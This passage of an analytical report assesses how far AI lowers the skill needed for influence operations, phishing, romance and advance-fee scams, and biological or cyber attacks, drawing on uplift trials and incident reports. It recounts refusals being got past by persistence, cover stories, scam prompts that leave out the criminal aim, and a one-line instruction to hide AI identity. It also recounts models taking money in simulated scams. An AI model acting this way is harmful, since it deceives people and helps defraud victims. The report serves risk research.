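Similar methods had worked before. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes a Chinese actor who placed Spanish-language articles attacking the United States in mainstream Latin American newspapers. In one of the February 2026 cases, African news sites published articles by "Dr Manuel Godsin", supposedly a Norwegian-trained academic. Investigators found no credible evidence that he existed, and his photograph matched one of a law student in St Petersburg. The operation's Facebook pages had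 little success. One had about 3,000 followers when Meta removed it.

Instead of building their own audience, these operators persuaded editors to publish their articles to readers who already trusted the outlet. AI makes this easier, since a convincing article in fluent English or Spanish used to require a competent writer. An amateur who is willing to invent a biography and send a lot of emails could now probably get published on a small news site. The documented cases all involve organised groups, though, so nobody has measured how often an amateur would succeed.

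Most of this evidence comes from OpenAI, which can only report operations that used its models and that it caught. It may miss operations that run open-weight models on their own computers or avoid attracting attention.

### The 2026 midterm elections

The US midterms in November 2026 gave campaigns a strong reason to try AI persuasion openly. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, cites an estimate that campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90% of this and lost heavily. If the advertisements had been very effective, Tadepalli argues, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points.

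The result is evidence against a large AI advantage, but it can't show that the advertisements had no effect. Republicans might have lost by more without them, and polls can be wrong for many reasons. An AI-generated advertisement may cost less to produce than one with actors, but like any other advertisement, it can't answer a viewer's objections as a chatbot can.

Text-message canvassing by chatbot more closely matches the experiments. Only 1.7% of the voters one campaign targeted replied to its chatbot, and 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. That is 17 to 34 of every 10,000 voters targeted.

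Suppose 1.7% of the people a campaign texted replied to its persuasive model, and all of them moved as far as the people in the overt conversation about basic income, which shifted an imaginary ballot by 21 percentage points. The campaign would gain about 0.36 points across its list (1.7% × 21), or 36 votes for every 10,000 people it texted. This is probably an overestimate, since people know more about candidates than about basic income and some replies would come from committed supporters. In a very close race, 36 votes in 10,000 could still matter.

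The most widely seen AI fake of the campaign spread differently. On 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared online falsely accusing James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate, of misconduct. It was probably AI-generated, and researchers linked it to Storm-1516, a Russian group known for fake whistleblowers. It had more than 850,000 views in its first day, before X suspended the account that posted it.

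The next morning, Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false claim to people who asked about it. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* (2026), former US intelligence official Jessica Brandt blames this on a "data void", a period when a rumour is already online but reliable reporting about it is not. A chatbot that searches the web during that period may find little except the rumour.

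Chatbots mostly debunked foreign propaganda when NPR and NewsGuard tested them, so the age of a story may matter a lot. If someone releases a fake shortly before a vote, the chatbots people use to check it might help spread it. Brandt argues that AI now distributes propaganda as well as producing it, though she adds that Storm-1516 may have been lucky. The fake still needed a large initial audience on X, and nobody has shown how many people heard the claim from a chatbot or changed their vote because of it.

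### Is attention the main limit?

Researchers disagree about how reassuring this record is. Tadepalli argues that experiments make persuasion look easy because participants have volunteered their attention, while a persuader online has to win it from people who can scroll past. Simon agrees that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening.

Cost estimates support this view. Simon cites an estimate by Chen, Kalla and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per voter won over, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. Generating the text costs almost nothing, but AI cuts the total by only a quarter to a half because campaigns still have to pay to get voters into the conversation.

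Linch rates today's AI between an average person and an average professional at persuasion in general, even though it has beaten experts in lab experiments. He defines persuasion broadly, to include capturing attention and building relationships, and gives more weight to AI's apparently modest effects in the world than to experiments. That is a reasonable way to judge overall influence, but it can mislead in a threat model because a single rating combines the ability to make a good argument, which AI gives to anyone, with resources that only some manipulators have.

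Other researchers worry more about what AI adds to an organised campaign. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) argues that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but she leaves open whether they change public opinion. She notes that Iranian state propagandists have used Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns. In Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025), Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency, calls the speed and scale of AI-run propaganda unprecedented.

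Nakasone's comments followed a leak of documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese technology company. A Lawfare podcast with DiResta and two researchers from Vanderbilt University describes the company's "Smart Propaganda System", which collects millions of pieces of data a day, builds psychological profiles and creates fake personas that are hard to expose. The documents concern operations aimed at Hong Kong and Taiwan. They are evidence of ambition and investment, but only weak evidence that the system changes minds, because they are the company's internal description of its own product.

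Some campaigns may also work in ways the Breakout Scale would miss. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* points out that an operation can succeed without going viral, for example by building relationships with a few people or joining a community. It cites a service, discovered by Anthropic in 2025, that used Claude to run fake personas promoting political views for paying clients. If such a persona spends six months becoming a trusted member of a local activist group, it may influence the group's decisions while remaining in Category 1.

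For mass persuasion, the evidence fits the sceptics' account better. If AI operations were changing the views of millions of people as much as laboratory conversations do, elections and polls would probably show it. Tadepalli goes too far, though, in arguing that such campaigns are hopeless. He cites OpenAI's first report, in which no operation scored above 2, but by the time he wrote, OpenAI had rated one operation 5 and three others 4.

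Small effects would be almost impossible to detect from outside. Even with random assignment and 2,566 survey responses, Velez and colleagues barely detected a shift of 0.034 standard deviations. An investigator looking at an influence operation has no control group and often doesn't know whom it reached. The lack of visible results is therefore weak evidence that campaigns aren't moving a large audience very slightly or a few people a lot.

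### Which delivery skills are still scarce

AI agents, which can carry out a series of tasks with little supervision, are most likely to reduce the cost of running accounts. The Chinese operators who wrote about data centres asked ChatGPT for code to log in automatically and manage interactions across several platforms. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) also describes their plans for believable personas, backup accounts and ways to keep Facebook from linking the accounts. Tasks like these once needed a programmer and many staff, but an agent could increasingly do the work of both. The operation stayed in Category 1 even with ChatGPT's help.

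Someone without those skills can buy an account instead. A Facebook page called "Farmtown5" became "Kenya Watchtower" before a Russian operation used it. An X account behind "Focus Lens News" had 17,000 followers, but it had posted for three days in 2014 and then gone silent for almost a decade, and OpenAI suspected that somebody had taken it over. The followers of such accounts may be fake or inattentive, so they are a poor substitute for an audience.

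Trust is getting easier to fake, at least at first glance. The International Burke Institute, the supposed Israeli think tank in Category 3, claimed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. Investigators checked 36 of its articles and found that 34 were copies of other people's work. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that ChatGPT mainly wrote posts promoting the institute. Those posts got few views, although some related Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers.

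Building long-term trust used to take a lot of work because somebody had to remember each target's life and reply every day. An agent can do that for hundreds of people at once, which could make slow, personal manipulation practical for small groups and individuals. The effects of a single conversation largely fade within months, but an agent could help sustain them by returning to the subject. The published political cases don't yet show how well such long-term manipulation works.

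An audience is still the hardest thing to obtain. Rybar's main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers, and a newcomer couldn't match that reach with a better prompt or a larger model. Money can buy some reach through advertising, local staff and events. A Rybar-linked user edited proposals with ChatGPT, including one for political interference in Africa with an annual budget of up to $600,000. Agents may make attention scarcer, because if everyone can run a thousand plausible personas, they will all compete for the same few minutes of a voter's day.

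Easy AI persuasion therefore most helps people and organisations that already have an audience, such as a popular streamer, the administrator of a large neighbourhood group or a company with its own chatbot. They already know how to deliver a message, and a chatbot can supply the arguments they lack. Someone who only wants to influence a small committee or a village election may not need a large audience, because they can contact every voter themselves.

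## Fraud and impersonation: where little skill may already be enough

A fraudster can profit from a success rate that would be useless to most political campaigns. A criminal who contacts 10,000 people and takes £500 from each of 36 makes £18,000, while a candidate who wins over the same share of the people contacted will rarely change the result.

Fraud also avoids other limits on political persuasion. The fraudster chooses the targets and can drop anyone who seems to doubt the story. Each success brings in money, even if most people delete the message. The victim only has to believe the story until the money has gone, so it hardly matters that AI's effect on opinions largely fades within months. But a fraudster also has to collect the money and avoid the police, which most campaigners don't have to do.

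A typical scam has five stages, and AI helps with some much more than others.

| Stage | What AI supplies | What the fraudster still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Finding targets | Web searches and short profiles of each person | A list of addresses or phone numbers |
| First contact | Fluent messages in many languages | Accounts and web domains that filters don't block |
| Building trust | Patient, attentive replies | Hours of copying and pasting, or software that runs the chat |
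| The request | Plausible reasons to pay, fake voices and faces | Judgement about when and how to ask for large sums |
| Moving the money | Little, in the published studies | Payment accounts and, for large sums, a way to launder the proceeds |

### Finding targets and writing to them

Phishing means sending messages that trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away information. Spear phishing tailors the message to its recipient, which works better but used to require someone to research each target. Two experiments tested whether AI can do that research and write the email.

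*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment on 101 people, recruited mostly around universities and told to expect targeted marketing emails. The researchers' tool searched the web for each person, wrote a profile and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write an email based on it. The profiles were accurate and useful in 88% of cases.

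For *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (2026), Czybik, Kouam and colleagues sent phishing emails to 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its security training. They ran small open-weight models on their own hardware, as a criminal might to avoid an AI provider's monitoring. They counted how many people clicked on a link.

| Type of email | Clicked (Heiding and colleagues) | Clicked (Czybik and colleagues) |
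|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by a person | 12% | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | not tested | 3.7% |
| Targeted, written by an expert | 54% | 24.2% |
| Targeted, written by AI | 54% | 10.0% |
| Targeted, written by AI and checked by a person | 56% | not tested |

AI matched the human expert in one experiment and did less than half as well in the other. The 54% figures come from groups of about 25 people, so the true rates could plausibly be from a third to three-quarters. Heiding and colleagues' expert also wrote one email for a whole group, while a senior researcher on Czybik's team spent up to seven minutes on each target. The German experiment used weaker models, and the employees knew a phishing exercise was coming. Both experiments used models much weaker than those available now.

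Czybik and colleagues probably overstate the gain from AI personalisation when they conclude that it almost tripled the click rate. Most of the generic emails went to employees about whom the researchers had found nothing online. Among employees with some public information, about 7% clicked on the generic email written by AI and 5% on the one written by a person. Compared with those rates, personalisation made people one and a half to two times as likely to click. People with the longest profiles clicked less often, at 6.3%, which was about half the rate of everyone else who received a personalised email.

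An expert's higher success rate matters less given how long the expert takes. The 100 handwritten emails took 11 hours and 40 minutes and produced 24 clicks. In the same time, the automated system could have written about 930 emails at about three cents each. At the click rate it achieved, those would produce around 93 clicks.

However, an amateur could not easily have built either system. Heiding and colleagues estimate that theirs took 260 hours to build, and it relied on a carefully tested prompt of more than 2,000 characters. Czybik and colleagues had to train a small model further before it wrote usable emails.

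### What an amateur can get from a chatbot

Reuters journalists came closer to an amateur's approach in *We set out to craft a phishing scam* (September 2025). They asked six popular chatbots for phishing emails aimed at older people. The chatbots mostly refused requests with a clear criminal purpose, but all of them helped after mild pressure or a simple cover story, such as a claim to be writing a novel.

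The full article, which the insurance publication Carrier Management (2025) reprinted, gives several examples. GPT-5 refused to help deceive older people into donating to a fake charity, then complied when the tester added "Please help". Grok refused to write an email asking pensioners for their life savings, but wrote one when a reporter made the same request in a new chat a few minutes later. Getting past these refusals took persistence more than skill. Some of the chatbots also advised on how to run the campaign, including when older people were likely to check their email.

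The reporters picked the nine most convincing of several dozen emails, and Heiding tested them on 108 older volunteers in California. Twelve people, or 11%, clicked on a link. For comparison, the article cites the security company Proofpoint, which found that 5.8% of simulated phishing emails that companies sent to their own staff succeeded.

These two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 11% counts people and the 5.8% counts emails. Most of the volunteers received more than one email. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) reports that 12 of 268 emails succeeded, or 4.5%. By that measure, the chatbots' emails did slightly worse than ordinary simulated phishing. The volunteers may have been unusually careful, since they knew they were in a study about emails, and no group received emails written by people. The test is good evidence that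 an amateur can obtain a usable phishing email, but not that the email will be better than one copied from an old scam.

A click is also only the first step in a fraud. One person who clicked, an 85-year-old retired physician, had entered his card details in a real scam the previous Christmas, but his bank blocked the payment.

### Winning trust over days and weeks

In romance-baiting scams, a scammer befriends or courts someone for weeks, then steers them towards a fake cryptocurrency investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI could build the trust these scams depend on.

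Twenty-two people chatted on WhatsApp with two strangers for seven days, without knowing that one was an AI agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. On the last day, each stranger asked them to install a harmless app. When the AI asked, 46% installed it, compared with 18% when the human asked. Participants also rated the AI as more trustworthy and sent it 70–80% of their messages.

Only ten people installed the app the AI recommended, against four for the human's. The AI recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle game, which may have appealed to fewer people. Ten other participants dropped out before the end. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, not criminals with months of practice. The researchers also asked everyone to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner, which a real target doesn't have to do.

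A single sentence telling the model not to reveal that it was an AI was enough to overcome the safeguards against impersonation. With this kind of prompt, versions of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 never disclosed that they were AI when the researchers asked them.

Making the agent run by itself was much harder. An ordinary chatbot replies instantly in perfect paragraphs and never writes first. Gressel and colleagues had to add delays, typing mistakes, daily summaries to keep track of earlier conversations, and a way of deciding when to restart a chat that had gone quiet. The agent still sometimes forgot a participant's name or introduced itself twice, though people accepted its excuses.

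An amateur can avoid most of this engineering by pasting messages back and forth by hand, as professional scammers already do. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in or around scam compounds in Southeast Asia, where criminal groups force trafficked people to defraud strangers online. All 34 interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. They pasted in victims' messages to get replies, and used it to polish their own drafts or translate them into languages such as Arabic and Spanish. This takes hardly any skill, but it takes time, which limits how many conversations one person can keep up.

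### Asking for money

Newer models can also run a simple scam from start to finish. Squire (2026), in *I Do Intend to Deliver*, prompted ten current models with a short, plain-language description of a common scam in which the seller offers free furniture, asks for a delivery fee in advance and never delivers. The same model played the buyer, with one of four personalities ranging from trusting to guarded. The buyer paid in 737 of 1,200 conversations, usually by the seller's third message.

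Grok 4.7 refused every time, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash took the money in 104 of its 120 conversations and Kimi K3 in 99. Claude Opus 5.5 usually played the seller but let the buyer pay on delivery, so it took money in advance only 25 times. Guarded simulated buyers rarely paid unless they had a way to find the seller again. Kimi gave 16 of them invented phone numbers, and all 16 paid.

These percentages don't show how many real people would pay. The simulated buyers all wanted the furniture and were willing to pay for delivery, and their instructions specified what would reassure them. A model may also be gullible when it plays the buyer, even if it is persuasive as the seller.

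Another reason not to read the result simply as willingness to steal is that the prompt never told the model, which was playing the seller, that the furniture didn't exist. It told the model to discourage collection and get the buyer to send money. Those instructions are suspicious, but a model could still reasonably treat the task as helping someone get rid of a patio set. In 133 conversations, the model recognised a possible scam and took the money anyway, sometimes on the grounds that it intended to deliver. This ambiguity is useful to fraudsters, who may avoid a refusal just by leaving the criminal part out of the prompt.

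Stealing larger sums seems to require more skill. In the scam compounds, low-level workers found victims and won their trust, then handed them over to senior specialists who persuaded them to invest. Gressel and colleagues' interviewees said that this stage required improvisation and close attention to a victim's doubts, and that managers considered it too important to leave to AI. Their accounts end in 2025, so managers may have changed their minds since. But nobody has published an experiment in which an amateur with a chatbot gets a large sum out of a real person, and ethical constraints make such an experiment unlikely.

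### Fake voices and faces

Impersonating a particular person makes some requests more believable. A scammer who wants money from a grandmother may do better by imitating her grandson's voice than by making any argument. According to Gressel and colleagues' interviews, the scam compounds routinely used face-swapping software in short video calls to "prove" that an invented lover was real. They also sometimes brought in a person to play the part.

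AI can also conduct the phone call. Squire cites experiments in which voice agents carried out common phone scams from start to finish. Squire also cites an experiment in which an agent got past a model's refusals by splitting a scam call into harmless-looking tasks. The newspaper report *AI-Powered Scams Drain Household Finances as Fraudsters Target Victims* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) names voice cloning as one of the techniques making financial scams more convincing.

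This is weaker evidence than the phishing experiments. An agent that completes a call hasn't necessarily fooled a worried relative, and news reports don't show how often cloned voices succeed where an ordinary caller would fail. The caller also needs a recording of the right person, the victim's number and enough family detail to answer a question or two. Someone who knows the family may already have all three, but a stranger would have to do some of the research that generic fraud avoids.

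### Getting the money out

Squire did not test payment accounts or marketplace listings, and the phishing experiments ended when the target clicked. If a scam fails at the stage these tests left out, the scammer earns nothing, however convincing the messages were.

The skill a fraud requires depends on the sum involved. To steal a $70 delivery fee, a fraudster needs little more than an account on a payment app and a listing that stays online for a few days. A romance-baiting group needs a convincing investment website, people to operate it and a chain of transactions that hides where the money went. A trafficked worker told Gressel and colleagues that copies of such websites cost a little over $200, including the source code. Laundering is harder to buy at such a low price, and senior staff handled it in the scam compounds.

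### Ready-made tools

Fraudsters don't need to have the skill that each stage still requires themselves. As with altered open-weight models, one skilled person can build a scam tool that many unskilled people use. In August 2025, Anthropic described a Telegram bot for romance scams that had more than 10,000 monthly users. The bot advertised Claude as a "high EQ" model, meaning one good at emotional conversation. The number of users doesn't show how many defrauded anyone, but it suggests considerable demand for ready-made AI scam tools.

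Such a tool can contain everything researchers had to supply in the earlier experiments, including a tested prompt, a persona and a model that doesn't refuse. The buyer doesn't need to know that a chatbot is more likely to comply with some wordings than others. Workers in scam compounds don't need to know this either, because their managers collect prompts that have worked and give them to the workers to paste in.

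Heiding and colleagues' economic estimates show why it matters whether a phishing tool comes ready-made. They valued the 260 hours needed to build theirs at about $16,000. They had no reliable data on how often a click leads to a payment, so they borrowed figures from legitimate online marketing. If 2.35% of clicks led to a payment, the middle figure, and the average payment was $136, a criminal in a low-wage country would have to email about 10,000 people to recover that cost.

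That estimate assumes that 54% of recipients click. If only 10% click, as Czybik and colleagues measured, and the other assumptions stay the same, the criminal would have to email about 90,000 people to break even. Few amateurs would invest months of work on those terms. But if 1,000 people shared the development cost, each would pay $16 and break even after about 90 emails. These numbers are very rough and leave out the time it takes to turn a click into a payment, but the thousandfold reduction doesn't depend on them.

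The same estimates suggest that an expert's supervision may not be worth paying for. At American wages and the middle payment rate, the fully automated tool earned about $66 an hour. When a person checked each email, earnings fell to $7 an hour, because checking took several minutes and barely increased clicks. Heiding and colleagues note that a single valuable target would be an exception.

Buyers of a scam tool still need people to contact and somewhere to receive the money, and they can buy some of this too. Workers in the compounds used social media profiles that cost $70 to $100 to set up with other people's identity documents. A beginner with a few hundred dollars could therefore assemble much of a scam without understanding how any part of it works, but would probably be easier to catch than an organised group.

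### What the fraud statistics count

Fraud losses are rising quickly, but most published totals include fraud of every kind. Americans lost $15.9 billion to fraud in 2025, 27% more than in 2024, according to Federal Trade Commission data cited in *Experian links AI adoption to rising fraud exposure in latest report* (Apetrei, 2026). People over 60 lost nearly $4.9 billion to online fraud in 2024, according to the FBI. Articles about AI often cite this figure, even though it covers all online fraud.

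Losses linked specifically to AI are much smaller. Americans lost $632 million to AI investment scams in 2025, according to *AI investment scams cost Americans $632 million* (Chowdhury, 2026). *Scammers Are Weaponizing AI For Their Nefarious Goals* (Sohail, 2026) puts American losses to AI-related scams at close to $1 billion. That is equivalent to about 6% of the Federal Trade Commission's total, although the figures may not cover the same cases.

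The true share could be higher, because victims often can't tell whether AI was involved. A person who loses money to a charming stranger online can't know that ChatGPT translated the messages, so the recorded cases probably overrepresent obvious uses such as fake videos of celebrities. But AI didn't necessarily cause every loss it was involved in. Someone who invested after seeing a fake video might have invested after seeing a well-written advertisement instead, so neither the 27% rise nor the $1 billion measures uplift.

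### Whether fraudsters needed AI

There is a good argument that organised criminals would have stolen nearly as much without AI. Squire cites a United Nations estimate that criminal groups have forced hundreds of thousands of people to run online scams. In one division of about 300 people that Gressel and colleagues studied, 87% worked on finding victims and building trust. They copied messages from scripts, and inexperienced newcomers learned the job quickly. Individual workers already needed little skill because somebody else had written the scripts.

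The phishing results also support this argument. Czybik and colleagues found no benefit from AI for generic emails. The AI email drew 3.7% of recipients, while one based on an old template drew 4.1%, and criminals have plenty of old templates. Insiders in the compounds also said trafficked labour was still cheaper than running AI models, which limited the incentive to automate.

That cost advantage may not last. In Squire's simulations, the cheapest models cost less than half a cent for each payment they obtained. Those conversations lasted only a few messages, so they don't show what a weeks-long romance scam would cost, but they suggest that the price of conversation is no longer a serious obstacle to small scams. AI also lets existing workers reach victims whose languages they don't speak.

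A worker in a scam compound could succeed without skill because managers supplied the script, the fake identity, the website and a specialist to take over at the end. A lone beginner had none of these, but can now get the script and the fake identity from a chatbot in an afternoon. AI therefore probably helps newcomers more than established groups, although the groups may still steal far more. A newcomer with a chatbot and a payment account can plausibly take $70 from a stranger, but taking someone's life savings still seems to require people who know how to overcome the victim's last doubts and launder the money.

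## How the evidence compares with uplift studies in biology and cyberattack

Nobody has compared novice fraudsters who use a chatbot with equally inexperienced ones who have only a search engine and some old scam scripts. Researchers in biology and cybersecurity have run such comparisons in their own fields, and developers use the results when deciding how to release a model. Manipulation researchers could copy their method, though the trials also show how quickly a reassuring result can go out of date.

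### How an uplift trial works

An uplift trial starts with people who have similar, usually limited, experience. Researchers randomly give half access to AI and leave the rest with ordinary tools, such as a search engine and online videos. Everyone attempts the same tasks within the same time limit. Graders who don't know which people had AI score the results. The researchers then compare how many in each group finished, how accurate they were or how long they took.

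An early cybersecurity study by Meta, *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), shows why random assignment matters. In it, 62 employees spent an hour on hacking challenges with a search engine, then an hour on different challenges with a search engine and the model Llama 3. Because everyone worked without AI first, any change in the second hour could have come from practice, tiredness or easier challenges.

Randomised trials still have problems. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run such trials, typically with about 110 participants. The interviewees described control groups who could easily use AI anyway, models that changed halfway through, and participants who varied widely in how well they used AI. One pointed out that a trial measures how well people use a model today, but a developer wants to know what they could do with it after several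 more years of practice.

Reporting uplift only as a ratio or only as a difference in percentage points can also mislead. Suppose AI raises the share of novices who complete a task from 1% to 3%. The success rate triples but rises by only two points, which adds 0.2 successes on average if ten people try and 2,000 if 100,000 do. A rise from 60% to 75% multiplies the success rate by only 1.25 but adds 15 points, so it produces many more additional successes for the same number of attempts. A ratio can make a tiny change look dramatic, but a difference in points can make it easy to overlook that a rare disaster has become three times as likely. Readers need both figures and some idea of how many people will try.

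### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest published trial of hands-on biology, held in the summer of 2025 at Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts. For eight weeks, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that resemble steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. All could search the web and watch videos. Half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off.

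Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the ratio of the two success rates means very little, since one more success in the AI group would have made them almost equal. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.25 to 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that 19% of the control group and 40% of the AI group would finish. They later calculated that, at the observed rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

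AI seemed to help with parts of the work. In the AI group, 69% of people grew healthy cells, compared with 55% of the control group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. A larger share of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. The researchers pooled the results from all five tasks and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, though anything from 0.74 to 2.6 times would fit the data.

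Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like and how to hold a pipette. The AI group rated the models as less helpful in the eighth week than in the second. Those who used the models most were no better at growing cells than those who used them least.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a later analysis by researchers at RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, suggests that bad advice held novices back as well as a lack of hands-on skill. Some people had taken the original result as proof that hands-on skill was the obstacle. On one task, 56 people in the AI group requested the right materials, but only 12 completed the task. The researchers checked the participants' notebooks and found that only 29 had gone on to use materials and a method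 that could have worked. The success rate at the hands-on stage was therefore 41% (12 / 29), not the 21% implied by the original count (12 / 56).

The people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in general, so the others might not have reached 41% with better advice. But the 2025 models made several serious mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, according to Rodriguez and colleagues. Newer models also handle badly written prompts better. The 5.2% completion rate is therefore a poor guide to what a novice could do with a current model.

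### Better results on paper

Novices gained much more from AI on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult problems from eight biology tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The models were from the same generation as those in the Active Site trial. With AI, the novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%.

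Zhang and colleagues describe the AI group as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from 5% without AI to 17% with it, an increase of 12 percentage points, or about 3.4-fold. The study was also less rigorous than a standard randomised trial. The researchers randomly assigned 47 people with scientific and programming backgrounds, most of whom did only one task. The other ten participants alternated between working with and without AI.

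Novices with AI beat human experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken. But the models alone often did better than novices using them. On a test of molecular biology, the best model scored 49%, while novices with AI scored 25%. Some novices had probably ignored good advice or asked the wrong questions. On a very difficult general exam, though, novices with AI scored 28% and the best model scored 21%.

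Developers' own trials mostly use written plans too, because nobody can safely ask a novice to carry out an attack. Zhang and colleagues note that in Anthropic's trials, Claude 4 notably helped participants plan how to acquire biological weapons, and that this contributed to the company's decision to apply stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4. They also note that some earlier uplift studies had only eight to ten participants.

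Amazon has published a much larger trial, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). It recruited 527 people with little or no relevant education to write plans for hypothetical chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. One group had only internet search and another had an unreleased model. The third wrote a plan without the model, then revised it with the model. Experts scored the plans without knowing which involved AI.

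Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scoring scale, both for new plans and for revisions. By that standard, the model gave material uplift only for radiological attacks, not for biological ones. Amazon then added safeguards and found that the radiological uplift no longer exceeded its limits. The experts still judged the model's instructions to be at or above expert level in 19% of the AI-assisted biology plans. A model can therefore explain things as well as an expert without helping people write measurably better plans than they could with a search engine.

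A more recent trial shows why the choice of comparison matters. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, compares novices who used the company's Beam model with novices who used a rival, Kimi K3. The sample was very small, the difference was not statistically significant, and Reflection concluded that neither model offered material uplift. The comparison alone can't support that conclusion, because two models could perform equally well and both be far more useful than a search engine. Reflection has started laboratory trials for more capable models.

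*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, warns against directly comparing uplift figures from written tests with those from laboratory work. The 3.4-fold gain on computer tasks and the 1.4-fold estimate for laboratory tasks measure different things, and neither measures the increase in the chance of an attack.

### Why a chain of steps keeps the floor high

AI can improve novices' written answers a lot while few of them finish a long project, because finishing requires success at every step. Suppose a project has five steps and a novice has a 60% chance of completing each one. If the steps are independent and the novice gets one try at each, the chance of completing all five is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. If AI raises the chance at each step to 75%, the chance of finishing roughly triples, to about 24%.

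Now suppose the last step requires practised manual skill, and a novice has only a 5% chance of getting it right. Even if AI makes the first four steps certain to succeed, the overall chance can't exceed 5%. So the skill floor stays high as long as there is one difficult step that AI doesn't help with, and it can fall quickly once AI does help. Real novices can try again, as the participants in the Active Site trial did, but each attempt takes time and materials.

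Obtaining materials is another obstacle. Active Site gave its participants a fully equipped laboratory and an inventory to choose from, so the trial did not test whether they could set up a laboratory and obtain supplies without attracting attention. Hong and colleagues also let participants do each task separately, without combining the tasks into one process. A person acting alone would have to do all of this, whereas a group could divide the work among people with different skills.

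Professional scientists face a milder version of the same problem. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall (2026) describes a report in which Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory.

Forecasters also expect the risk to rise more slowly than novices' success. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they considered a future repeat of the Active Site trial in which AI made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with only a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

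### Novices and cyberattacks

Cybersecurity researchers have run similar trials, and their results changed much faster. RAND ran one between September 2025 and January 2026 for Britain's AI Security Institute, asking 157 people to attempt three simulated attacks from start to finish (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*). Half could use AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

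Most of the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among people with more technical experience. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. Novices benefited most in the first steps, which Aguirre and colleagues attribute to AI giving them basic skills and motivation to continue. Half of the people with AI received refusals, and 40% of those needed at least three follow-up messages.

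When RAND published these results in May 2026, they no longer described what a novice could do. The following month, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reported that Claude Code, an agent that can run commands on a computer, had solved every one of the same challenges in less than an hour using Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models, for a total of under $20. The researchers used plain prompts that contained no meaningful knowledge of cybersecurity, and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

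No novices took part, so this was not an uplift trial. The researchers presumably knew when the agent was on the right track, and nobody was defending the simulated systems. But the agent completed attacks that nearly all of the human participants had failed to complete, and it needed almost nothing from its user. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install the software can now solve such challenges. The change came from replacing a chatbot that explains what to do with an agent that does it, so the user no longer has to understand the explanation.

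A hacking competition offers weaker evidence for the same conclusion. According to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*, about 73% of the teams using AI agents solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the human-only teams, and the advantage was greatest among lower-ranked teams. Teams were not randomly assigned to use AI, so those that used it may have been more skilled or committed to begin with.

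In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also reported a marked rise since September in real attacks involving AI. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that attackers were combining cheap open models, or illegally resold access to other models, with software originally made for testing companies' defences. This made their attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but none of the weaknesses they exploited was new.

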